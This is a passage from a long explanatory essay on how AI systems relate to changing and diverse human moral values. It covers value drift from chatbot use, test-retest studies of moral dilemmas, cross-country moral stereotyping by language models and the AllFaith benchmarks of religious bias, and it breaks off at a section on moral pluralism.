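Immediately afterwards, the chatbot users put more weight than the readers did on personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their obligations to others. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, and it had almost disappeared by the next task, which nobody did with a chatbot. The three chatbots moved people's values in a similar direction, but the researchers found no sign that people's values became more alike.

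This counts against one ordinary conversation locking in values, but it doesn't rule out a lasting effect from daily use over several years. The effects of deliberate persuasion may also last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgements had an effect for two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

### Breaking the loop

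One remedy is to stop a model from treating repeated reports as new evidence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to use information about where each report came from. After eight retellings of a report, the models' confidence had drifted about 90 per cent less than with ordinary training. But the researchers supplied each report's history, whereas a chatbot usually can't tell whether a user's opinion came from experience or from an earlier conversation with the same chatbot.

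Another remedy is to update the system faster. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people who each have a personal assistant. *V* is a person's values, *M* is the assistant's picture of them, and *E* is the set of values that works best in current conditions. Without random changes and the influence of friends, their equations are:

*M*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*t*) + *λ*[*V*(*t*) − *M*(*t*)]

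*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + *α*[*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)] + *w*[*E*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)]

The assistant learns the person's values at rate *λ* and pulls the person back towards its picture of them with strength *α*. The person learns from experience at rate *w*. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the person's values eventually lag behind by:

gap = (*v* / *w*)(1 + *α* / *λ*)

Suppose *v* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1. Without an assistant, the gap is 0.1. An assistant with *α* = 0.2 that learns slowly, at *λ* = 0.05, increases it to 0.5. If the assistant learns ten times faster, the gap is only 0.14.

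Users may not notice that they are falling behind, because in the model people rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both are out of touch with current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and conclude that alignment should adapt as values and conditions change. Their evidence comes from equations and simulations, not real users.

They also say that *E* is not a moral ideal, and that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary. If a society begins to persecute a minority, joining in may be the easiest way to get along. An assistant that quickly learned its user's new values would then restrain the user less than one that still reflected the old values.

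## Asking the same people twice: telling moral change from noise

A system that keeps up with its users' values has to recognise when those values have changed. This is hard because people sometimes answer the same moral question differently a few days apart without having changed their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) put the same dilemmas to several hundred people more than once over up to two weeks, to find out how often answers change and how this affects programs that learn from them.

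### One kidney, two patients

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient: number of dependants, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, hours of work the patient could do afterwards, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, level of obesity, and chance of rejecting the kidney.

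Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients in a different order each time so people would not recognise them. In one easy pair, seven facts favoured the same patient, and the other patient's only advantage was gaining 15 years of life instead of 10. In one of the hardest, the first patient had waited longer, could work more, had no violent crimes and had a normal weight. The second had more dependants, would gain five more years, drank less and was less likely to reject the kidney.

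Participants were meant to complete five sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The results cover the 404, who may be more careful than the people who dropped out.

Keswani and colleagues found that, when a pair of patients was repeated, participants departed from their usual choice in 6 to 20 per cent of answers on average, depending on the pair. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had found similar rates in a smaller study with up to ten sessions. In their second experiment, 52 people departed from their usual choice about 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs, and no more than 1 per cent of the time on three easy ones. Accidental clicks explain little of this,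 because the program asked people to confirm each choice and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time.

### What random error would produce

Suppose a person's values never change, but one answer in ten is wrong at random. Two sessions disagree if exactly one of the two answers is wrong:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

A person who randomly departs from her usual answer 10 per cent of the time will contradict herself 18 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice, even if she never changes her mind. Keswani and colleagues' figures count departures from a usual answer, so they are comparable to the 10 per cent rather than the 18. Random errors at rates of 6 and 20 per cent would make any two answers disagree about 11 and 32 per cent of the time, respectively.

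A third session helps, because a random error is equally likely in any session, while a change of mind persists. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 people who answer the same question three times:

| | Same answer each time | Only the first differs | Only the second differs | Only the third differs | Sessions 1 and 2 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes, 10% errors | 730 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
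| Nobody changes, 14.2% errors | 634 | 122 | 122 | 122 | 244 |
| 100 people change after session 1, 10% errors | 666 | 154 | 90 | 90 | 244 |

After two sessions, the second and third groups are indistinguishable, because 244 people in each have given two different answers. After three sessions, the third group has far more people whose second and third answers match each other but not the first.

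This test assumes that errors in different sessions are independent. If a relative's illness affects someone's answers for ten days, the effect will look like a lasting change in a week-long study. The dilemmas also had no option for a tie. A participant who thinks both patients have an equal claim may choose at random and reverse half of her answers, although she has made no error and her view is stable.

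### Signs of a real change

Keswani and colleagues argue that the reversals are not just random noise, because they were more common when a participant found the pair difficult, used many facts or took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because someone with fixed values will also reverse difficult decisions more often than easy ones. They counted a pair as difficult if the participant's scores for the two patients were close, and turned the gap into a probability of choosing the higher-scoring patient, using the same curve as Lahoz-Beltra's simulated vehicles. On that curve, a person chooses a patient who leads by 2.2 about 90 per cent of the time, but one who leads by 0.4 only about 60 per cent of the time.

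In a second test, the researchers looked for changes in how people weighed the facts. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). Independent errors would not produce this pattern, so it suggests that some people's judgement drifted.

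However, part of the disagreement between such models comes from fitting them to only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who always followed one rule, and the models fitted to its separate sessions still agreed only 88 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 to 85 per cent for real people. More than half of the disagreement in that study could therefore have arisen even if each person had been consistent. Keswani and colleagues correct for chance agreement but do not include a simulated chooser.

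They then divided participants into four groups, according to whether their repeated answers and their models were more or less stable than the median:

| Answers | Models | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few facts, and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more facts |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout |
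| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts, and changed their weights considerably |

The simplification in the first two groups is the clearest systematic change. For the last group, the paper reports a strong correlation (0.74) between the session number and the shift in weights. But it measures the shift as a running total that cannot fall, so some correlation is inevitable.

### What this did to predictions

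For each participant, the researchers trained two kinds of small neural network on 80 per cent of the person's answers and tested them on the rest. One kind, adapted from the DPO method for training chatbots, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. They also trained GPT-2, an old language model, on everyone's answers together. The difference between those two groups was then only 5 points, but GPT-2 predicted every group worse than the individual networks did.

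Random errors would produce such a gap even if nobody's values changed. If a person departs from her usual choice 20 per cent of the time, a program with a perfect model of her values will still mispredict 20 per cent of her choices.

A better sign of change is a program that gets worse as its training data ages. Keswani and colleagues trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased significantly over time in three of the four tests. But the increase was small. For networks trained on the first session, the error rate rose by less than one percentage point each time the number of questions since training doubled.

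### Which preference to follow

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should align with the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these when someone's preferences change. They think it should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention.

The participants who simplified their decisions show how hard it is to apply this. Suppose a woman considers six facts in her first session but only years of life gained in her fourth. Her choices would be the same whether she was tired, in which case the system should follow her first answers, or had worked out what matters to her, in which case it should follow her last.

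Engineers can give recent answers more weight when people's views change, or train a system to tolerate random errors. But if they give more weight to a participant's recent answers when she was merely tired, the system will mistake the effects of fatigue for her moral views. People whose answers stay inconsistent may not have formed a view yet, and Keswani and colleagues suggest asking them about more cases or showing them the contradictions.

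The study covers only days, so it could miss larger changes, which may take years. The participants were members of the public whose decisions had no consequences, and a transplant doctor might be more consistent.

### Lasting change over years

Sociologists have longer records. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers a survey question at time *t*:

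active updating: *y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *v*(*t*)

settled dispositions: *y*(*t*) = *U* + *v*(*t*)

Here *v* is the effect of the person's recent experiences, and *U* is a fixed tendency from earlier in life. Suppose the question is whether a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as one who stays at home, and the person has just made friends with a working mother. In the first model, the friendship permanently changes the starting point for later answers, while in the second its effect wears off.

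The American General Social Survey interviewed some people three times, about two years apart. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used these interviews to test 183 questions in up to three groups of people, or 536 cases in all. Their method uses much the same logic as the table of three sessions above. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of cases and active updating in 16 per cent. The rest were inconclusive. Even where updating fitted better, it may have involved only a few people.

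Four years may be too short to detect some changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites evidence from longer-running surveys that attitudes change after major transitions in adult life.

### How a society changes its mind

A society can change even if most adults keep their views, as older generations die and younger ones with different views replace them. It can also change because individuals are persuaded one at a time, or because an event such as a court ruling or a war affects people of all ages at once. Sociologists call this last kind of change a period effect, and it may be permanent or fade within a year.

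American opinion on same-sex relations has changed in more than one of these ways. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used answers from 39,772 people in the General Social Survey. The share who said sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" was 11.8 per cent in 1973, 13.6 per cent in 1990 and 58.3 per cent in 2018.

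To separate generational replacement from change within generations, they estimated how acceptance varied with the year of the survey and with the year of a person's birth. Multiplying the first effect by the length of the period gives the change within generations. Multiplying the second by the rise in the average birth year gives the contribution of replacement:

| Period | Change within generations (points) | Generational replacement (points) |
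|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The columns do not add up exactly to the observed change, because the method fits straight lines to an uneven trend. In the first period, younger people were more accepting, but each generation became less so over time. These two effects almost cancelled out, so a builder who looked only at the national figure would have seen little change. After 1991, both effects moved acceptance in the same direction.

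Each round of the survey sampled different people, so it can't show which individuals changed their minds. It also can't fully separate ageing from the other causes, because a person's birth year and the survey year together determine their age. Events and gradual persuasion both appear as change within generations. Kranjac and Wagmiller mention possible causes, including the legalisation of same-sex marriage in Massachusetts and more people knowing someone openly gay, but do not claim to have isolated any.

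The trend has since reversed slightly. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2001 and 71 per cent in 2022, but 64 per cent in 2023 and 62 per cent in May 2026. Generational replacement cannot explain a fall of seven points in one year, because it is too slow and, in the earlier data, pushed opinion in the other direction. Since 2022 the figure has fallen by 21 points among Republicans and hardly at all among Democrats, though some people may also have changed party.

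### How fast to update

Suppose a system stores an estimate of public opinion, *E*, and adjusts it after each annual survey, *S*:

new *E* = old *E* + *λ*(*S* − old *E*)

The learning rate, *λ*, plays the same role as in Tomašev and colleagues' model of personal assistants. At 1, the system copies the latest survey, and at 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way towards it. A low rate averages out random errors but makes the estimate lag behind a real trend. The General Social Survey's figure for acceptance rose by about 1.9 points a year after 2004. If that had continued indefinitely, and each survey had a typical random error of 2 points, the results would be:

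| Learning rate | Eventual lag (points) | Typical random error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 |

With a large survey and a strong trend, fast updating is clearly better. A single person's answers are much noisier. If one answer in ten is a random error, a system that copies her latest answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while one that uses the majority of her last three is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But when she really changes her mind, the second system keeps using her old answer until she has given the new one twice.

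A builder also has to choose a learning rate before knowing whether a change will last. Gallup's drop from 71 to 64 per cent in 2023 could have been sampling error, a brief reaction to events or the start of a decline. A system with a learning rate of 1 would have moved to 64 per cent immediately, and would have been wrong if opinion had recovered the next year. A system with a rate of 0.1 would have moved only to 70.3 per cent. If the next two surveys had also shown 64 per cent, it would still have reported about 69 per cent, five points too high.

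Updating more often does not help if the data is old. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) uses international surveys in which people rate homosexuality from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). It dates every answer to the last year of the survey wave, so a figure labelled 2022 may come from interviews in 2017. A builder who relied on the label could mistake opinion from before the pandemic for opinion after it.

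The right speed also depends on how the system uses the estimate. A chatbot that tells users what Americans think should report the recent fall promptly, but the fall gives it no reason to treat gay users worse. Before changing the rules for the system's own behavior, a builder could require evidence that a change in opinion has lasted and a justification other than its popularity. ProgressGym's extrapolation from past centuries has the same problem, since a trend does not show whether the new norm is better.

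### Asking for reasons

Suppose a participant gives the kidney to patient A in one session and to patient B in the next, and the system asks her why. She might give any of these answers:

- "I misread the waiting times." The system should discard the mistaken answer.
- "I no longer think past crimes should count." This is a change of values, and it affects every comparison in which the patients' criminal records differ.
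- "I've learned that heavy drinking is often an illness." Her values may be the same as before. If the factual claim turned out to be wrong, she might change back.
- "They both deserve it, so I just picked one." The system should record a tie.

The choice alone looks the same in all four cases. The system can also check a stated reason against her later choices. If she says that crimes no longer count, those choices should stop depending on crimes. Other people can dispute a reason too, which they cannot do with a bare choice, so stated reasons would meet part of Talat and colleagues' demand that people be able to challenge the norms a machine applies.

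Surveys of whole societies can also record the same answer from people who have different reasons for it. Someone who answers that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" may approve of them, or may think that other people's relationships are none of her business. Two people who give that answer for these different reasons could disagree about whether a school should teach children about gay couples. The Moral Machine likewise recorded whom visitors would spare, but not why.

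But people do not always describe their own reasons accurately. Keswani and colleagues asked those who completed all five sessions to rate how much each fact had influenced them, and compared the ratings with the weights in the fitted models. The mismatch was largest among people with the most stable answers, who said they used more facts than their choices suggested. They may have been describing how they thought they ought to decide, and some may prefer a system that follows that description to one that copies their actual choices.

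Explaining every choice would also be tiring, and tired people give worse answers. A system could instead wait until a new answer contradicts an old one, then show the person both and ask which she stands by. But she may still defend an old answer she no longer believes, because people like to appear consistent. The system would therefore need to make it as easy to say "I've changed my mind" or "I don't know" as to confirm the earlier choice.

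## Today's chatbots across countries and faiths

People in nearly every country ask chatbots for moral advice, often without saying where they live or what they believe. Researchers have tested whether the models can identify what people in a given country value, and whether their advice is even-handed across faiths.

### Estimating the morals of 48 countries

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral questionnaire. They compared the models' estimates with answers from about 90,000 people in those countries.

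The questionnaire comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns but that cultures give them different importance. It covers six:

- **Care**: compassion for people who suffer
- **Equality**: equal treatment and equal shares
- **Proportionality**: rewards that match merit
- **Loyalty**: solidarity with one's group
- **Authority**: deference to leaders and traditions
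- **Purity**: sanctity and the avoidance of degradation

An older version had a single "fairness" scale instead of separate scales for equality and proportionality. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* found little evidence that the older version worked outside the West, but reported better results for the new one in 19 countries.

People rated each statement from 1 to 5. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass, and the results reveal a key blind spot* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers put every question to the models ten times, which produced 103,680 answers. They calculated how far the estimates for each country were from the survey using *D*, the distance Takemoto used for the Moral Machine, but over six concerns instead of nine effects. *D* is about 0.73 whether a model is 0.3 points too low on all six concerns or 0.3 points too high on all six,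 so the direction of the errors has to be checked separately.

The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority for Western countries, and they underestimated equality and purity for most countries, especially less Western ones. *D* was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

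To check whether English was the problem, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the concerns of non-Western people. A separate comparison across 63 countries, based on a theory of morality as cooperation, showed the same pattern.

The survey has weaknesses too. People answered online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than most people in their countries. People in some countries also tend to choose higher numbers on any rating scale. If Nigerians do this, part of the apparent underestimate reflects how they use the scale, not how much they care about morality.

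The models' errors were smaller in countries with a freer press, perhaps because those countries publish more text about what their people think. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, suspects that the later training that makes chatbots polite and safe also contributes to the errors, since it often relies on Western reviewers. He points out that people misjudge other groups in similar ways, so a person might guess no better than GPT-4, though far fewer people would rely on that person's guesses.

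All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate. Most of the evidence here on models from 2026 concerns religion.

### How often chatbots mention religion

The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI released the first results of its AllFaith Benchmark in Athens on 26 May 2026. According to Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026), the consortium's members come from four universities with religious ties: Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish).

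*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in which 27 models answered 150 questions about everyday life but not about religion, such as whether friends may lie to each other or how to save a marriage after an affair. An answer passes if it mentions any religion, religious practice or religious leader, so advice to talk to a priest would be enough. On average, the models passed on 8.4 per cent of the questions, or about 13 of the 150.

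The researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each person read ten questions and rated how likely they thought it was that an answer would refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives these figures, and notes that the published results cover 14 of the models:

| Topic | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion |
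|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The true gap is probably smaller, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. But this selection doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models rarely mentioned religion in the full set either.

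The survey also asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people" rather than one with a chatbot. Someone who expects a friend to mention prayer may not want a machine to do so. The average rating was close to 3, which meant "maybe".

The scoring may also be stricter than the description suggests. In one answer about how to deal with past mistakes, GPT-5.4 recommends talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The paper presents this as having no religious content, although a spiritual advisor could easily count as a religious leader.

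Wingate and colleagues conclude that models treat religion as a subject for philosophy and neglect it as a practical help in grief or marriage. But one part of the paper lists grief among the topics where models mentioned religion most, and another part lists it among those where they mentioned it least.

Chatbots are not always wrong to leave out religion. When asked "How old is the universe?", GPT-5.4 answered 13.8 billion years and summarized the evidence. Wingate and colleagues present this as an omission because many Americans expected religion to come up. A mention of religion would be more useful to someone who asks how to comfort a grieving mother, since the mother's faith may have mourning customs. The researchers suggest that a chatbot could mention religious help as one possibility or ask whether the user would like it, but they do not want religion in every answer.

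### Advice about changing faith

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes the consortium's other main test. The researchers posed as a user who had belonged to one faith all their life and now felt drawn to another. They asked 20 models about each of the 182 (14 × 13) possible changes between 14 identities, which included atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also scored 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4's score was within one point of their consensus 88 per cent of the time.

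Christianity Daily reports how often the models responded favourably to joining each faith:

| Faith or position | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
| Agnosticism | 70% |
| Bahá'í | 63% |
| Catholicism | 61% |
| Average of all 14 | about 45% |
| Evangelical Protestantism | 33% |
| Sunni Islam | 32% |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 3.1% |

With 20 models and 13 starting points, each faith is the destination in 260 answers, so a rate of 3.1 per cent would mean that only about 8 answers favoured joining the Jehovah's Witnesses.

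For their main result, Israelsen and colleagues use a different measure. They calculate a model's preference for a faith as its average score for joining minus its average score for leaving. The result was positive for Catholicism and negative for the Jehovah's Witnesses in all 20 models. Agnosticism was disfavoured on average, despite its 70 per cent, because leaving it scored even higher than joining it.

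The averages hide large differences between models. The models treated Buddhism neutrally on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. Claude models tended to discourage any change of faith and other companies' models tended to encourage it, so the advice a user gets about converting depends on which model they ask.

### What an unbiased rate would be

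Israelsen and colleagues accept both a model that supports every conversion and one that urges caution about every conversion. No particular rate of support is therefore right in itself, and zero or 100 per cent would be equally fair as long as it applied to all faiths.

A model can meet their standard of symmetry, *J* = *L*, without treating faiths equally. Suppose it gives Judaism a score of 3 for both joining and leaving, and gives agnosticism 6 for both. Both faiths' scores are symmetrical, but the model discourages people from becoming Jewish and encourages them to become agnostic. Israelsen and colleagues therefore also measure how far each faith's scores are from the model's averages.

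Preferences for different faiths also depend on each other. An answer about moving from A to B counts once towards joining B and once towards leaving A, so the values of *J* − *L* for all 14 faiths must add up to zero. Suppose a model gives every move the neutral score of 4, except moves to the Jehovah's Witnesses, which it scores 2. The Witnesses then have a preference of −2, and each of the other 13 faiths gets about +0.15 even though the model scored joining it as neutral. This effect is far too small to explain the strong support for joining Catholicism, but it could decide whether a faith near zero looks favoured or disfavoured.

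It is harder to judge whether some differences are justified. GPT-5.4 told a Protestant who was drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses to be very cautious, and mentioned pressure to conform and the shunning of people who leave. It was more encouraging about Orthodox Christianity. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, David Wingate, who leads the consortium's academic work, said that anyone could list grievances about any religion, and called the unevenness indefensible. The paper on conversion is more careful. It says that treating faiths differently is not necessarily biased, since they differ in how much they demand and in whether they accept new members.

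The paper's position is more convincing. A good adviser would ask the same questions about every faith, such as what the person would have to give up and what would happen if they later left, but the answers would sometimes differ. The adviser would also ask where the person lives, because leaving Islam is a crime in some countries. Researchers could test whether a model is reacting to facts or to a name by describing a group's practices with and without naming it, then comparing the advice.

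### What developers do

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, quotes this remark and describes how other companies have approached the problem. Altman's phrase leaves open whether a faith would be weighted by its number of followers, by how much they have written, or in some other way. Lahoz-Beltra set arbitrary weights for religious values by hand, but anyone could read them.

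Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in May 2026 that it had met scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It did not list the traditions. The company said it wanted to learn how good character forms, not to align Claude with any one tradition. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, attended a meeting with Christians from several denominations. Anthropic's staff explained how their models work, and the visitors then discussed questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican.

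Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the guidelines the two companies publish for their models. Both documents do deal with moral disagreement in general. Under the Model Spec, models should fairly describe the significant views on a contested question. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should approach ethics without dogma and stay uncertain between competing moral views. The constitution describes human moral traditions as still growing and allows that Claude's ethics may grow too, but conventional behaviour remains the default.

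Such general guidance doesn't cover how a chatbot should answer when a tradition has revised a teaching. If a Catholic asks about the death penalty, for example, the answer has to reflect the 2018 change to the Catechism, but the guidance doesn't settle whether the chatbot should also mention that some Catholics dispute the change.

### Objections to extracting morals from religions

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to treating religion as a rule book. He thinks this view suits religions with a central scripture, mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that asks followers of every religion for their moral principles will get clear answers from some and distorted ones from others, because not all of them see their religion mainly as a system of ethics. A family that keeps a household shrine, for example, may care more about performing the rites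 properly than about any principle it could write down.

The AllFaith test of conversion depends on clear boundaries between religions. Tomoko Masuzawa, a scholar of religious studies, says in The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral* that people who practised what we now call Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Yet the test includes questions about "becoming" Hindu, as if this were the same kind of step as becoming Catholic, which involves instruction and a formal reception into the Church.

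Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar and member of Meta's independent Oversight Board, worries about how AI models combine traditions. He thinks a living tradition can absorb outside ideas and grow, but gradually and in its own way. AI, he says, often "throws it all together" without making sense of any of it, or pulls every tradition towards a middle that may favour Western religions.

Carozza's objection matters when religious teachings change. When Catholic teaching on interest or execution changed, Catholics could find out who had changed it and what reasons they gave. If a chatbot blends Catholic and secular views into one answer about execution, a Catholic reader can't tell whether the Church has changed its teaching or the model has mixed that teaching with secular views.

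### The case for consulting faiths all the same

A company that consults nobody will still release a model whose answers reflect some view of religion. Wingate suspects that the near-absence of religion from chatbots' answers is accidental, and would rather companies chose a policy deliberately, even one he disagrees with. He also doubts that secular advice is neutral. If a chatbot suggests friends, family and a therapist to a grieving widow, but never her rabbi, its advice already favors some kinds of help over others.

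People inside a tradition also notice mistakes that outsiders miss. Daniel Feldman, a rabbi at Yeshiva University, is tired of hearing the misconception that kosher food is food a rabbi has blessed. An engineer who believed this would not think to test for it.

Outside scrutiny has probably led to improvements before. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 66 per cent of GPT-3's continuations of a prompt about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for other religious groups. Wingate says companies then worked to reduce hostility to Muslims and Jews, and that newer models are much better. He guesses nobody did the same for the Jehovah's Witnesses.

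This history supports testing more than meetings, because researchers could measure the problem and check whether it had gone away. It also shows that groups with organised advocates are more likely to get attention. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints came up with the idea for the consortium, and none of the consortium's four universities is Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist. David Zvi Kalman, who interviewed Wingate, worries that such projects treat religion as a set of special interests seeking better treatment, when faiths could speak about AI on behalf of everyone.

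Keane's objection is strongest when a company wants a list of principles. It is weaker if the company asks believers to correct errors or describe how their community reaches decisions, because neither requires them to reduce their faith to rules.

### Ways of adapting a model to a culture

The easiest way to adapt a chatbot to a country is to name the country in the prompt. Zewail and colleagues did this in every question, and the models still misjudged non-Western countries. A model can only use what it has already learned about a country, so if it learned little about Morocco, it may answer with a stereotype.

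Prompting a model in the local language does not necessarily make its moral judgements match local values. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared a model's moral judgements in several languages with large international surveys of values. The judgements varied by language, but the variation did not reproduce the differences between countries, and the match was best for Western countries.

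The errors depended on the subject. On personal and bioethical questions, the model's answers stayed close to Western values in every language. It judged conduct that harms civic life strictly, with little difference between countries. On political violence, its answers varied too much. A developer who tested only one of these subjects could wrongly conclude that the model generally exaggerates cultural differences or generally erases them.

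*EvalMORAAL* (2025) cites evidence that GPT-4's judgments were more consistent across languages than those of smaller models. Consistency is an advantage on questions such as whether torture is wrong, but a model that gives the same advice in Arabic and English about caring for elderly parents may be applying one community's norms to speakers of both languages.

A builder can instead train the model further on local data. In 2023, Aida Ramezani and Yang Xu trained an old model, GPT-2, on international surveys. Its estimates of moral norms across countries improved, but its estimates of norms among English speakers got worse. A larger model might avoid this trade-off. Builders would still have to collect the data, and national figures would hide disagreements within a country, as they did in the Moral Machine.

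The tests of conversion advice suggest that the later training companies use to shape a model's behaviour can have a large effect. Differences between models, including how each one treated particular faiths, accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in scores. Israelsen and colleagues think this is too much to come from the original training text alone, and suspect the later training. They inferred this without access to the companies' training data.

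Consultation can provide knowledge that surveys miss, such as why two Buddhist communities mourn differently. But there is little evidence of its effect on models. Anthropic's account of its meetings describes who took part and what the company hoped to learn, but not whether Claude's answers improved. A company could run the AllFaith tests before and after acting on the advice. Wingate told his interviewer that he had not yet rerun the benchmark on newer models.

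### A country without a year

These methods specify a country, a language or a faith, but usually no date. Zewail and colleagues' models had to estimate what the average Indonesian thinks, without being told whether that meant an Indonesian today or one from the years that dominate the training text. Some of a model's error could therefore come from outdated information rather than a stereotype. Further training on a survey has a related problem, because it only brings the model closer to opinion in the year of the survey.

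Religious practice changes as well. GPT-5.4's warning about the Jehovah's Witnesses mentioned "disfellowshipping", or expelling a member. In 2024 the Witnesses stopped using that term and allowed members to greet expelled people briefly at meetings. Expulsion still has serious social consequences, so the warning had some basis, but a person deciding whether to join should hear about the current rules.

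Researchers could test for this by asking a model about the same country in two different years. If the model gives Gallup's 2022 figure for American acceptance of gay or lesbian relations for 2026 as well, despite the fall in between, its answers account for the country but not the date. The same test would be much harder for Morocco or Nigeria, where fewer surveys have repeated the same moral questions.

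## The objections from moral pluralism

Suppose a hospital gives patients and their relatives the same AI assistant. A scan shows that an elderly man has incurable cancer. His daughter asks the assistant not to tell him, because in their family the relatives hear bad news first and decide when to pass it on. That evening he asks the assistant what the scan showed. Whether or not it tells him, one of them will have reason to feel wronged, and referring him to a doctor only gives the doctor the same choice.

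Moral pluralists think such a conflict can arise without anyone having made a mistake. If they are right, there are at least five objections to a machine that gives a single moral verdict, though not everyone who raises them is a pluralist.

### No neutral community

Making an assistant follow the norms of the patient's community means taking a side, because someone must choose the community and decide who speaks for it. A man might have been born in a country where families usually hear a diagnosis first, but have lived in Britain for forty years, attend a Methodist church and have worked as a nurse. Those communities could give him different advice, and members of each community disagree among themselves. Some patients in his country of birth want to know their diagnosis, and some British patients would rather not.

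In *Algorithmic Injustices*, Birhane and Cummins (2019) propose starting from the people a system affects most, rather than from what benefits the majority. In the hospital case, that is presumably the patient. This is a useful correction to averages, but someone still has to decide who is most affected. The daughter could argue that she is, because she will nurse him through his last months and live with the result for decades.

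A builder could also attach norms to individuals instead of communities. SocialBot, a program by Olson and colleagues that learns users' privacy preferences, stores each person's norms separately, so a dissenter's norms never merge with her neighbours'. Before it reveals a fact about someone, it checks only that person's norms. In the hospital, this design would consult the man's wishes but not his daughter's.

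Many people would accept that result, but it isn't neutral, because the design is based on the assumption that information about a man belongs to him. His daughter thinks a diagnosis belongs to the family. The best defence is that no system can avoid such assumptions, and that a builder who states them openly at least lets people object or go elsewhere, although going elsewhere is hard for a hospital patient.

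### Values without a common scale

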